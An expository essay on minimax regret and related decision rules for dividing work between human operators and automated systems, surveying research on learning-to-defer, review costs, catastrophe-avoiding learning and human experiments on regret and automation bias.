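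The uncertainty in Manski's work usually comes from missing outcomes rather than from an unknown base rate. A doctor sees how a patient fares under one treatment but never learns how the same patient would have fared under the other. Suppose a clinic's software chose the treatment for 30 percent of past patients, of whom 80 percent recovered, and doctors chose for the other 70 percent, of whom 90 percent recovered. The software may have been assigned sicker patients. If it had chosen for everyone, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 24 percent (if none of the doctors' patients had recovered) to 94 percent (if all of them had). If doctors had chosen for everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 63 to 93 percent. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives these bounds and shows that the width of each equals the share of patients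 who had the other treatment, so more records of the same kind would not narrow them.

On these figures, minimax regret assigns 31 percent of future patients to the software. This is the sum of the 24 percent of all past patients who recovered under the software and the 7 percent who failed to recover under the doctors. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) notes that a treatment's share rises with its own observed success and falls with the other treatment's. The largest regret is 0.31 × 0.69, or about 21 percentage points in the recovery rate.

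A clinic might well find 31 percent too high for software with the poorer record. It can narrow the ranges by assuming more. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records imply that their patients' chance of survival is 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent and 50 to 100 percent. If the three groups of patients have the same chance, it must lie between 50 and 60 percent, the only range that fits all three records. That conclusion no longer follows if one clinician attracts sicker patients. Manski criticizes much policy research for making assumptions of this kind without good grounds in order to produce a single number.

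The case for splitting is stronger if doubling a regret makes it more than twice as bad. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret before averaging it over the samples a study might have drawn. The minimax rule then always splits, however narrow the remaining uncertainty, and a treatment's share changes smoothly with the strength of the evidence for it.

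### When a split is unacceptable or impossible

Dividing alarms between a computer and an operator wrongs nobody, but patients, defendants and loan applicants may object if their cases are divided this way. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" often require a planner to treat everyone alike. The clinic should then assign all patients to whichever decider would have had the larger share, in this case the doctors. Equal treatment raises the clinic's largest regret from 21 to 31 percentage points.

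Some decisions cannot be divided, such as whether to fit a storage tank with an automatic trip. The plant could decide by tossing a weighted coin, and Manski's mathematics would be the same, since a 46 percent chance of automating everything gives the same expected regret as automating 46 percent of cases. But few managers would want to justify a coin toss to an accident inquiry, and the plant would be left with the result for years, bearing the full regret if it was the wrong choice.

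A split also means paying for both the operator and the machine. At the plant, it lowers the largest regret from 0.557 to 0.300, so it stops being worthwhile if running both costs more than an extra 0.257 per case. The calculation also assumes that the operator performs as well when handling half the alarms as when handling all of them, which Gan and Gan's model of fading skills gives reason to doubt.

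### An option nobody wants can change the choice

The main objection to Savage's rule is that its choice between two options can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the machine's manufacturer offers a more sensitive setting that misses no faults but acts on 13 percent of false alarms. It costs 1.299 per case at a base rate of 0.1 percent and 1.288 at 0.9 percent. The cheapest cost available at 0.9 percent is now 1.288 instead of 1.441, so the regrets in that column change:

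| Regret | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.9% | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, old setting | 0.649 | 0.153 | 0.649 |
| Operator | 0 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| Machine, sensitive setting | 0.899 | 0 | 0.899 |

Under Savage's rule, adding the sensitive setting changes the choice from the operator to the machine at its old setting, even though the sensitive setting ranks last and the other two options are unchanged. This cannot happen when options are ranked by expected cost, because each option's expected cost depends only on that option. Under Wald's rule the choice also changes, but to the sensitive setting itself, which is reasonable because its worst cost, 1.299, is the lowest of the three.

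The objection matters in practice because a salesman who wanted the plant to automate could bring that about by listing a setting he never expected to sell.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the sensitive setting is relevant because it is the best choice if the base rate is 0.9 percent. Adding an option can change the regret of the others only if the new option is best in some possible circumstances, so the salesman would gain nothing by listing a setting that always did worse than an existing one. With the sensitive setting available, the operator is also further from the best achievable performance at 0.9 percent than the plant had supposed. If regret means the shortfall from the best available option, it should grow when a better option is added.

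That reply explains why the regrets change, but not why the change should reverse a choice between two options whose costs are the same as before. Splitting the cases, if the plant can do so, partly solves this problem. Adding the new setting to the list then raises the machine's best share from 46 to 59 percent rather than reversing the choice. The machine still runs at the old setting, and the largest regret is 0.38. A plant that has to choose one decider can't use this solution. It should at least fix the list of options before anyone calculates a regret, and include only settings that it would be willing to run.

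### Why not put a probability on the base rate?

Bayesians express all uncertainty as probabilities, so instead of using either rule they would have the plant judge how likely each of the two candidate base rates is and minimize expected cost. At even odds the operator costs 1.199 on average and the machine 1.245. The machine becomes cheaper once the chance of the higher rate passes 54 percent. A plant that keeps the operator is therefore acting as though that chance were below 54 percent, and Bayesians think it should say so and defend the figure. Splitting the cases between operator and machine minimizes expected cost only at exactly 54 percent, where every way of dividing them costs the same.

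Savage's rule also depends on judgment, because someone has to choose the range of possible base rates, and that choice can change the answer. If the plant had set the upper limit at 1 percent instead of 0.9, the operator's largest regret would have been 0.708 and the machine would have been the minimax regret choice. The answer changes at an upper limit of about 0.96 percent. Someone too unsure to put a probability on the base rate is unlikely to know its upper limit that precisely.

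The objection to the Bayesian approach is that a probability without evidence behind it can lead to a harmful decision. Suppose the manager puts an 80 percent chance on the higher base rate and automates everything. If the 80 percent is sound, the expected regret is only 0.13 per case, which is 0.17 less than with the split. If it was a guess and the base rate is really 0.1 percent, the regret is 0.649 per case, more than twice the split's maximum. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio took this position on climate policy, where dozens of research groups run different models and nobody has a reliable way to rank them. They applied minimax regret across the models instead of averaging the projections.

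Manski mentions an approach between these two, in which planners who can state a range of probabilities but not a single one minimize the largest average regret over that range. If this plant's manager knows only that the chance of the higher base rate is between 50 and 80 percent, the machine's average regret is at most 0.325 and the operator's is at most 0.446, so the plant should automate.

Savage's minimax regret rule matters more the longer the probabilities stay unknown. With 300 alarms a year, the plant can expect 0.3 real faults a year at the lower rate and 2.7 at the higher. If it considers the two rates equally likely at first, then investigates every alarm for a year and finds no real fault, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 8 percent, and the operator is clearly the better choice. The plant therefore needs the rule only until it has enough data. The clinic cannot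 resolve its uncertainty by waiting, because that uncertainty concerns outcomes that never happened.

### Improving a risk score without making it worse

Courts face the same problem as the clinic. In Dane County, Wisconsin, software computed a Public Safety Assessment for people who had been arrested, to help a judge decide whether to release them on a signature or require cash bail. The assessment included a flag for anyone who scored at least 4 points for the risk of a new violent crime. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) looked for a better flagging rule. Because the existing rule had no exceptions, nobody with 5 points had ever been assessed without a flag, so there was no direct record of what would happen if the county stopped flagging such people.

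Their method works out the worst result for each candidate rule that is consistent with the data and some assumptions, such as that the effect of a flag does not jump too sharply between neighbouring scores. It then picks the rule whose worst shortfall against the existing rule is smallest. This shortfall is regret measured against the existing rule, whereas Savage measures regret against the best choice available. Because the existing rule's results are on record, subtracting them doesn't change the ranking, so the method amounts to Wald's rule. If the assumptions hold, the new rule is no worse than the existing one, apart from a risk of statistical error that the analyst sets in advance. Because the method is cautious, it can miss possible gains. In a constructed example, it improved outcomes by 2.5 percent, while full knowledge would have allowed an improvement of 4.2 percent.

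The data came from a field experiment with 1,891 cases, which randomized whether the judge saw the assessment. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the harm of a flag at 1 and varied the harm of a violent crime. If a crime is less than 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raises the threshold from 4 points to 6, which removes 95 percent of the flags. Otherwise, the threshold stays at 4. The switch at 11 implies that, in the worst case the data allow, removing eleven flags leads to about one extra violent crime. Whether a crime is really 11 times as bad as a flag depends on what a flag does to a defendant, since a note in a file does little harm but several weeks in jail may lead to the loss of a job.

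When Ben-Michael and colleagues let the method change the points for each risk factor as well, it returned to the original rule once a violent crime counted as five times as bad as a flag. They then counted the harm of the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of the harm of the flag, because the decision is closer to what matters. With this change, they found no new rule they could call safe unless they ignored statistical error altogether. The assessment had only small effects on the judge's decisions and on what defendants did afterwards, so the experiment could not show that a different assessment would do better.

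So the existing rule stayed in place mostly for lack of evidence against it, which doesn't show that 4 is the right threshold. A county that had started at 6 would have had no record of assessments that flagged people with 5 points, and the same method would probably have led it to stay at 6.

### Harm done and harm allowed

The method used in Dane County protects the existing rule through its choice of comparison, but error costs can protect it too. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, start from the medical principle "do no harm", under which killing a patient who would have lived without treatment is worse than failing to save one who would have died without it. Both patients count only as dead in an ordinary table of costs, so to reflect this difference the cost has to depend on what would have happened under the other decision.

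The same idea applies to automation if "treating" a case means taking it from the operator and giving it to the machine. Suppose 100 cases fall out like this:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 82 | 8 |
| Machine wrong | 6 | 4 |

The machine is right in 90 cases and the operator in 88. Automating would help in 8 cases and do harm in 6, so if all errors count alike, the plant should automate. If harm done counts one and a half times as much as harm allowed, the 6 harmed cases weigh as much as 9, which is more than 8, and the plant should keep the operator. In the formula of Ben-Michael and colleagues, with no penalty for the switch itself, automating requires a gain in accuracy of at least the extra weight on harm times the share of cases harmed. Here the gain is 2 percentage points and the required gain is 0.5 × 6, or 3 percentage points.

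With a weight of 1.5, this plant keeps whichever decider it already has, so the operator benefits only from being there first. Errors that only the machine makes count as caused by the plant's decision to automate, while those that only the operator makes count as errors the plant failed to prevent. If the machine had been in place already, replacing it with the operator would help in 6 cases and harm in 8, and the 8 would weigh as much as 12, so the plant would keep the machine.

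The 6 and the 8 are normally invisible. Even a randomized trial shows only the totals, 90 right and 88 right, and those totals fit any number of harmed cases from 0 to 10. The plant is back to choosing without knowing, and the rule it uses decides how much better the machine has to be. If the operator is right 88 percent of the time and harm done has a weight of 1.5, the formulas give these thresholds for automating:

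| Rule | Accuracy the machine needs |
|---|---|
| All errors count alike | 88% |
| Minimax regret | 90.4% |
| Smallest worst-case loss against keeping the operator | 92% |

Minimax regret asks for less than the last rule because it also counts what the plant would lose by wrongly keeping the operator.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, some of whom had a catheter threaded into the artery of the lung as a diagnostic test. On average the catheter raised deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points, though it may have saved some patients. As the rules gave more weight to harm done, they recommended the catheter for fewer people, and the recommendations changed less under minimax regret than under the worst-case comparisons. Using the catheter on almost nobody could have denied a useful procedure to as many as 25 percent of patients,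 while using it on almost everybody could have harmed as many as 30 percent.

Giving some extra weight to harm done is defensible, because a company that changes a working system is responsible for what the change causes, and the people harmed did not ask for it. But a worker killed by a missed leak is just as badly off whether the operator or the machine missed it. Manski describes a similar preference for the status quo in medical research, where researchers often recommend staying with the standard treatment unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. A company that wants to give harm done extra weight should choose the weight openly, since the plant in the example would automate at a weight of 1.3 but not at 1.4.

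Alarms allow a better measurement than catheters do, because the operator and the software can both classify the same alarm. A plant that inspects every alarm during a trial run of the software can therefore count the 6 and the 8 directly. A court cannot do this for a defendant in jail, because nobody can observe what he would have done on release.

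## Regret that accumulates while a system learns when to ask a person

A plant can inspect every alarm during a trial, but not indefinitely. Once the software is in use, alarms arrive one at a time. For each one, the software either decides alone or asks the operator, and it learns only from the outcomes it observes. Its early choices will be worse than its later ones, so researchers judge it by its cumulative regret over a long run.

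The benchmark is usually still the best fixed rule, or policy. It may treat cases differently, such as by asking about every alarm from one sensor and none from another, but it can't change over time. If the software's choices cost 3,400 over 1,000 alarms and the best fixed policy would have cost 3,000, the regret is 400, or 0.4 per alarm.

How fast total regret grows matters most. If it grows more slowly than the number of cases, *T*, the average regret per case, which is the total divided by *T*, shrinks towards zero.

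| Growth of total regret | 100 cases | 10,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases | Average at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × *T* | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| *T*^(2/3) | 22 | 464 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| √*T* | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| log *T* | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.00001 |

At 300 alarms a year, the plant would need 33 years to reach the 10,000 column, while a lender with 1,000 applications a month would need ten months. Such guarantees are therefore most useful to organizations that make many small decisions.

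### A guarantee when experts come and go

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, prove such a guarantee for a system in which the available experts and their reliability change from case to case. Their algorithm scores every possible answer and every available expert, and normally takes the option with the highest score. The feedback shows only whether that option was right and what it cost. To learn about the other options, the algorithm sometimes picks at random, and it gives extra weight to results it was unlikely to see. The probability of a random pick falls from 10 percent at case 1,000 to 1 percent at case 1,000,000.

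The regret grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), provided that one of the linear scoring rules the algorithm can use would do at least as well as the others on every case. The bound also contains a multiplier that rises with the number of answers and experts. With four answers, three experts and every other constant set to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 7,400 cases, so it provides no useful guarantee before then.

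Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, √*T*, for streams in which one option stands out on every case. With 10,000 cases, the best option must have 99 percent of the total score on each one. The answers' scores add up to 1 and no expert can score more than 1, so an expert can never have more than half the total. The faster rate therefore applies only when one answer is almost certainly right and no available expert is worth asking, which makes it of little use for deferral. Dang and colleagues do not claim that their own test data meet the condition.

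### What a system never finds out

This algorithm learns whether its own answers were right, but many systems don't. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes earlier models in which the system receives the correct label only when it decides, and others in which it receives the label only when it abstains. A lender is in the first position, since it sees repayments only on the loans it grants. A company whose language model answers customers is often in the second, because nobody learns that an answer was wrong unless an expert checks it.

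*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies the second position. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and a review costs 25, so the system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below 75 percent. In one group of queries, the model reports high confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time. Accepting an answer from this group costs 30 on average, which is more than the cost of a review, so the system should ask a person.

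Suppose the system relies on the model's record so far. It sends the first query to an expert, and there is a 70 percent chance that the model is right. If it is, the record is one out of one, which is above 0.75, so the system stops asking about this group. Because it never receives another label from the group, its estimate stays at 100 percent and it loses 5 on every later case. If the estimate were too low instead, the system would keep asking, and the new labels would correct it.

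Saketos and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic rule, based on the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the record rather than on the record itself. For a run of 10,000 cases, even a perfect record clears the 0.75 threshold only after 40 reviews. A model that is right 70 percent of the time would get its first 40 answers right less than once in a million attempts.

They tested the rule on language models, which answered each question 20 times. The confidence level was the share of answers that agreed. On medical exam questions, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, was right only 79 percent of the time when all 20 answers agreed. Its average regret, with the cost of a wrong answer set at 1, was as follows:

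| How the system judges the model's accuracy | 10,000 cases | 50,000 cases | 200,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic rule | 52 | 84 | 115 |
| Record so far | 234 | 1,181 | 4,718 |
| Reported confidence, taken at face value | 258 | 1,291 | 5,156 |

The regret of the last two rules grows in proportion to the number of cases, so their average regret per case never falls. The record-so-far rule also depends heavily on early luck. With a smaller model on mathematics problems, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs of 100,000 cases. This model's confidence was nearly calibrated, and taking it at face value led to a regret of only 102, compared with 299 for the pessimistic rule. Learning therefore adds needless regret when the confidence is already sound, though a company can't know that without checking. The experts in these tests were answer keys that never erred, and no people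 took part.

### The price of expert labels

The pessimistic rule pays for reviews of answers that were good enough to accept. Saketos and colleagues prove that every efficient learner has to do this. A learner is efficient if its regret grows more slowly than any power of *T*, whatever the model's true accuracy.

The proof compares two worlds that differ only in the model's accuracy on one group of queries. In the first, the model is accurate enough to act alone on that group, and in the second its accuracy is just below the threshold. The learner can tell the worlds apart only from completed reviews of queries in the group. If it rarely asked for review, it would behave almost the same way in both worlds and repeatedly lose money in the second. The loss from this mistake is proportional to *T*, so an efficient learner must make the probability of making it shrink almost as fast as 1/*T*,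 which takes a number of reviews proportional to log *T*.

With no queue, the number needed in the long run is about log *T* / *d*, where

*d* = *h* log(*h*/τ) + (1 − *h*) log((1 − *h*)/(1 − τ))

Here *h* is the model's accuracy in the group, τ is the threshold, and *d* measures how well one review separates the two worlds. With the costs above, the formula gives these rough figures:

| Model's accuracy | Reviews in 10,000 cases | Reviews in 1,000,000 cases | Avoidable cost of each | Regret over 10,000 cases |
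|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64 | 96 | 20 | 1,280 |
| 80% | 1,315 | 1,973 | 5 | 6,600 |

Learning about the group at 80 percent adds more regret, even though each unnecessary review wastes less, because an accuracy so close to the threshold takes far more reviews to establish. If the number of cases grows a hundredfold, the number of reviews needed grows by only half. Learning about groups well below the threshold adds no regret, since the system should be asking a person about those cases anyway.

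The formula assumes that the model's accuracy never changes. Once a group has cleared the threshold, the system rarely reviews its cases, so if a model update lowered the group's accuracy to 70 percent, the drop would go unnoticed among the older results. A company could guard against this by reviewing a random 1 percent of accepted answers for as long as the system runs. In the 95 percent group, this would cost 0.2 per case, while an unnoticed drop would cost 5 per case. Regret would then grow in proportion to *T*, which is faster than the logarithmic rate, but random review is probably still the better choice wherever models change often.

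### A threshold that moves with the queue

Reviews take time as well as money. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds a congested review queue to the standard model. The classifier learns from moderators' decisions about posts, but those decisions arrive late when the queue is long. Platforms typically use fixed thresholds, which don't account for this delay.

In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the cost of asking, which is the review fee plus the extra waiting that one more query causes. The confidence threshold below which it asks therefore falls as the queue grows. In their main tests, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, each waiting query costs 0.03 per round, and the expert finishes a case in 35 percent of rounds. The threshold in the last round is then 0.69 when the queue is empty,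 0.35 with four queries waiting and 0.09 with seven. It is no higher in earlier rounds, when a new query also delays later ones. At eight queries the queue is full, and the system must accept the model's answer.

Ignoring the queue greatly increases regret. When the expert finished a case in only 20 percent of rounds, two rules that didn't account for waiting kept the queue full about half the time and had more than 200 times the regret of the best queue-aware rule.

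But minimizing average cost in this way means accepting the worst answers when the experts are busiest. That may be tolerable for customer queries that arrive independently, as the model assumes, but alarms don't arrive independently. At Milford Haven they came in a flood because something was wrong, and a threshold of 0.09 would have left almost all of them to the software when errors were most dangerous.

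### Asking without adopting the answer

In the settings described so far, the system adopts every answer it pays for. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that instead corrects the expert's answer after paying for it, using a formula that it fixed before seeing the answer.

Correcting experts' consistent errors can change which of them are worth asking. Suppose the true value is either −0.3 or 0.3 with equal probability, and the system's free prediction is 0, so its squared error is always 0.09. An expert who always answers 0.3 too high has the same squared error, so a system that adopts answers unchanged would never pay a fee for one. Subtracting 0.3 makes the expert's answers perfect, and therefore worth any fee below 0.09. Similarly, an operator who always overestimates leaks may be more useful than you would expect from their error rate.

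The system has to learn the correction from the answers it requests. At first the correction is poor, so the expert looks useless and the system may stop asking before it has learned enough. Montreuil and colleagues counter this with a bonus for experts whose corrected answers could still turn out to be good. They prove that regret grows no faster than √*T* × log(*T* + 1) if errors stay within known limits and fairly simple formulas describe both the best corrections and the remaining errors. Their benchmark, which is more demanding than a fixed policy, makes the best choice of expert and correction on every case, knowing the probabilities but not the answer.

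In tests on one artificial and three weather-based data streams, the method had a lower average cost than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. On data from a weather station in Jena, its cost was 3.71, against 4.02 for the next best. As the fee rose fiftyfold, the share of cases in which the system asked fell from 96 to 0.1 percent, and the method's advantage almost disappeared (4.174 against 4.182). When rival rules for choosing whom to ask could use the same corrections, one matched it on three of the four streams. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from choosing better when to ask.

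These experts were forecasting programs and simulated sensors. The method also requires the true outcome of every case, whether or not it consulted an expert. Those outcomes are available in weather forecasting but not in the courts.

### Small averages and rare disasters

All these bounds assume that losses have a known limit. Dang and colleagues scale every cost to lie between 0 and 1, and the other bounds also rise with the largest possible error. Suppose the worst event at a plant is an explosion that costs $1 billion. On a scale where that explosion counts as 1, a $20,000 shutdown counts as 0.00002. Over 10,000 alarms, a regret of √*T* would then equal the cost of 100 explosions, and a regret of log *T* would equal the cost of about nine. Actual regret may be lower, but a manager could not accept either bound as a guarantee.

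Average regret can stay low even when a system makes a disastrous mistake, because one avoidable explosion in a million alarms adds only 0.000001 to the average on this scale. A system can also have zero regret and still make many errors. In one of the tests by Saketos and colleagues, a review cost 3 and an error cost 2, so the best policy was never to ask a person. The system followed that policy and had no regret, but about a third of its answers were wrong.

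How a system explores matters more at a plant than its rate of regret. With three options (shut down, keep running or ask the operator), the schedule of Dang and colleagues would choose at random about 700 times in 10,000 alarms, and about 230 of those choices would be to ignore the alarm. If 1 percent of alarms are real, it would ignore two or three real failures this way. The pessimistic rule explores by asking the operator, which is much safer. If an error costs 1,000,000 and a review costs 25, the rule would need about 457,000 reviews with no software errors before it let the software act alone, so it would ask throughout a run of 10,000 alarms. It would still have to let the software decide whenever the queue was full.

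Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume the learner can recover from every mistake, and essentially rely on trying everything. The paper replaces the sum of losses with a product, multiplying the chances that each case passes without catastrophe to get the chance of surviving the whole run. An extra risk of 0.1 percent per alarm looks excellent as an average regret, but over 10,000 alarms it leaves about a 1 in 22,000 chance of survival.

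*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore sets a stricter target, under which the total regret of a run, not only the average, must approach zero as the planned run gets longer. Under this target, a system built for 1,000,000 cases must take less total risk than one built for 10,000. Because regret can't fall once it has occurred, the system built for the longer run has to be more careful from the start.

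### What budgets and constraints cost

Plaut and colleagues let their learner ask a limited number of questions of a mentor, who always says what the mentor would do. They show that, in general, a learner must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of rules that a learner could master in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero. This guarantees only that the learner does almost as well as the mentor, so a system that learned from the operators at Belle would have learned to ignore the alarm.

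A company may instead cap the number of consultations. Reid and colleagues did this in a 2024 model of deferral to a single expert, but they assumed a particular statistical form for the expert's performance. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues consider that assumption too restrictive in practice. They limit consultations during training, before the system goes into use. The correct answers are already known at that stage, so the method only has to choose which experts to consult on which cases. It consults at most one expert per case, and only where the routing rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the consultations. Its theory assumes that at least one expert is right on every case, so a company may have to hire more experts.

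In live use, a group of queries at 80 percent accuracy needs about 1,300 reviews in 10,000 cases, and the tests by Saketos and colleagues had 21 confidence levels. With a budget of 500 reviews, a company can't establish whether the model should act alone in that group, however it chooses which queries to review. It has to accept the model's answers without enough evidence or raise the budget.

The simplest constraint is to always ask a person about the dangerous cases. If 5 percent of a plant's alarms could signal an explosion, and asking about each of these costs 20 more than letting the software decide, the rule adds an average cost of 1 per alarm. Its regret relative to a policy without the constraint therefore grows in proportion to *T*, and learning cannot reduce it. The rule keeps the software from experimenting on those alarms, but it still depends on an operator who is available and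 answers correctly.

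## Experiments with people: anticipated regret, over-reliance and distrust

How well operators respond to an alarm depends on their skill at telling real alarms from false ones, on which mistakes worry them most, and on whether they trust the machine too much or too little. Economists and psychologists have studied the effects of worry and trust in experiments, mostly on young people making choices on a screen.

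### What the other option would have given

In Loomes and Sugden's 1982 regret theory, people value an outcome partly by comparing it with what the rejected option would have given. Sugden (2015), in *The history of ‘Regret Theory’*, recalls that he and Loomes learned of Bell's and Fishburn's very similar theories only late in writing their own paper.

Suppose someone chooses option A, which turns out to be worth *a*, when option B would have been worth *b*. The result is worth *a* + *R*(*a* − *b*) to them, where *R* adds something for rejoicing if A did better and takes something away for regret if it did worse. If they had chosen B, the result would have been worth *b* + *R*(*b* − *a*). The advantage of A over B therefore depends only on the difference *d* = *a* − *b*:

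*Q*(*d*) = *d* + *R*(*d*) − *R*(−*d*)

Nobody knows *d* in advance, so the person works out *Q*(*d*) for each thing that could happen, multiplies it by the probability of that happening, adds up the results and chooses A if the total is positive. Unlike Savage's minimax rule, this method requires probabilities.

If *Q* is a straight line, the choice is the same as under expected value. For people who are averse to regret, *Q* curves upwards, so a difference of $20 weighs more than twice as much as one of $10. A made-up example is *Q*(*d*) = *d* + *d*²/100 for positive *d*, with *Q*(−*d*) = −*Q*(*d*).

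A warehouse robot might have a 90 percent chance of picking up an item safely. Dropping the item causes $100 of damage, and calling a worker instead costs $12. The robot's expected loss is $10, so using the robot is the better choice by expected value. Calling the worker wastes $12 if the robot would have succeeded and saves $88 if it would have dropped the item. On the invented curve, these differences count as 13.4 and 165.4. Weighted by their probabilities, they become 12.1 against calling the worker and 16.5 in favour, so someone with this curve would call the worker.

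The same person can also take more risk than expected value recommends:

| Robot's chance of success | Robot's expected loss | Worker's cost | Choice by expected value | Choice with this *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 | $12 | Robot | Worker |
| 30% | $70 | $68 | Worker | Robot |

In the second row, calling the worker would probably save $32 but might waste $68, and regret gives the larger difference more than proportional weight. Regret raises the robot's deferral threshold from 0.88 to about 0.92 when help costs $12 and lowers it from 0.32 to about 0.27 when help costs $68.

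An experiment that Loomes published in 1988 shows the effect with lottery tickets numbered 1 to 100. Option A pays a prize on tickets 1 to 40, and option B pays £12 on 60 of the tickets. The experiment measured how large A's prize must be to make the two equally attractive. Expected value gives £18, whichever tickets B pays on. Han Bleichrodt, who spoke at the same 2015 session as Sugden, reported answers of £17.52 when B paid on tickets 41 to 100 and £22.58 when it paid on tickets 1 to 60. Each option's odds and prizes are the same in both versions, and only the comparison on each ticket changes. An upward-curving *Q* implies an answer below £18 in the first version and above £18 in the second, as Loomes found.

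The effect of anticipated regret also depends on what people expect to learn after they decide. In the Dutch Postcode Lottery the winning number is a postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket can discover that they would have won. According to Marcel Zeelenberg, a psychologist at Tilburg University, anticipated regret helped to predict whether people expected to play that lottery, but not whether they expected to play the State Lottery, where people without a ticket have no number to check.

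### Measuring regret in a warehouse

Jiang and Wang (2018), in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*, measured *Q* for the choice between robot and worker so that a robot could predict what the worker would choose in its place. As in the example above, nothing is lost if the robot's attempt succeeds, while the worker never fails but has to leave other work.

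Fourteen graduate students in mechanical engineering at Clemson University took part, and two were excluded as outliers. Each student first named a sum whose loss they would seriously regret, which set the scale for all the other amounts. A screen then showed the costs, probabilities and expected values of the two options, robot and human, and the student rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I prefer Robot to Human". The software adjusted the robot's chance of success after each problem until the student liked both options equally or had answered ten problems. Because people adjust too little from their starting point, alternate rounds began from opposite preferences.

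Each point of indifference fixes one ratio on the curve. Suppose the worker costs $50 and a dropped item costs $90. Calling the worker wastes $50 if the robot would have succeeded and saves $40 if it would have failed. A student who maximizes expected value will be indifferent when the robot has a 44 percent chance of success. If the student is indifferent at 40 percent instead, then 0.4 × *Q*(50) = 0.6 × *Q*(40), so the $50 difference weighs 1.5 times as much as the $40 one, rather than 1.25 times. Later rounds compared 40 with 60, then 60 with 30, until eight comparisons had linked nine points from 10 to 90. An error in an early comparison carries over to the later ones. Jiang and Wang also fitted a second curve, which converts each stated probability into the weight the student gives it.

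The fitted curves predicted 77 percent of the students' choices in a separate set of ten problems. The students answered that set twice and repeated their answers only 72 percent of the time, with one student as low as 30 percent. Where a student was consistent, the prediction was right 92 percent of the time. The curves did about as well as any model could with such changeable answers, but Jiang and Wang don't report how well a plain expected-value rule would have done, so we can't tell how much accounting for regret improves the predictions. Loomes argued at the 2015 session that regret is only one of many things people attend to, and that the same person may decide the same problem differently on another occasion.

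The theory is also hard to apply to the warehouse. If the robot drops an item, people can see that calling the worker would have been better, but if the worker picks it up, they don't find out whether the robot would have managed. Judging by the lotteries, people should feel little regret over a needless call, so a worker on a real shift may call for help more often than the fitted curves predict.

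### Ten robots and one operator

In *Respect Your Emotion*, Jiang and Wang (2019) used one student's curves to run a simulated search team. Ten robots looked for 100 objects in 1,000 cells. At each cell a robot could accept its own detection, with a penalty of 30 if it was wrong, or ask an operator who was never wrong. The penalty for asking was larger the further back in the queue the robot had to wait.

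In the first condition, the sensors were right 70 percent of the time, and getting help cost 1.5 at the front of the queue, 3 in second place and so on. In the second condition, the sensors were no better than chance, and getting help cost 10, 20 and so on.

| Condition and decision model | Calls for help | Objects found | Duration (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap help, regret | 970 | 100% | 385 |
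| Cheap help, expected value | 349 | 66% | 168 |
| Costly help, regret | 44 | 15% | 58 |
| Costly help, expected value | 134 | 19% | 72 |

The regret model led to many more requests for help when help was cheap and far fewer when it was costly, which matches the two rows of the warehouse example. But the sensors also got worse as help became more costly, so the simulation can't separate the two causes.

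The team found every object, but it had almost stopped using the robots' own detections. The robots visited each cell only once, so 970 calls mean that the operator inspected 97 percent of the cells. The 621 extra calls cost at least 930, and the 34 extra objects were worth 1,020 at 30 each. The calls actually cost more than 930, since many robots waited further back in the queue, but the operator also prevented some false alarms. Jiang and Wang report neither the number of false alarms nor the total cost, so it is unclear which model did better overall.

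*Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search* (Jiang and Wang, 2022) proves that finding the best queue under an extended regret theory reduces to a sorting problem, which a computer can solve quickly. It again concludes that the regret model has the advantage, based on simulations that now use data from three earlier subjects, but nobody has yet worked alongside these robots.

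### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Jiang and Wang's operator never doubts a robot or makes a mistake, but real operators have to judge whether to believe the machine. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it too readily given that accuracy. Either can cause a miss, because an operator may accept a mistaken all-clear or dismiss a correct warning.

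Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found automation bias in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored their instruments less well than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out (errors of omission) and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

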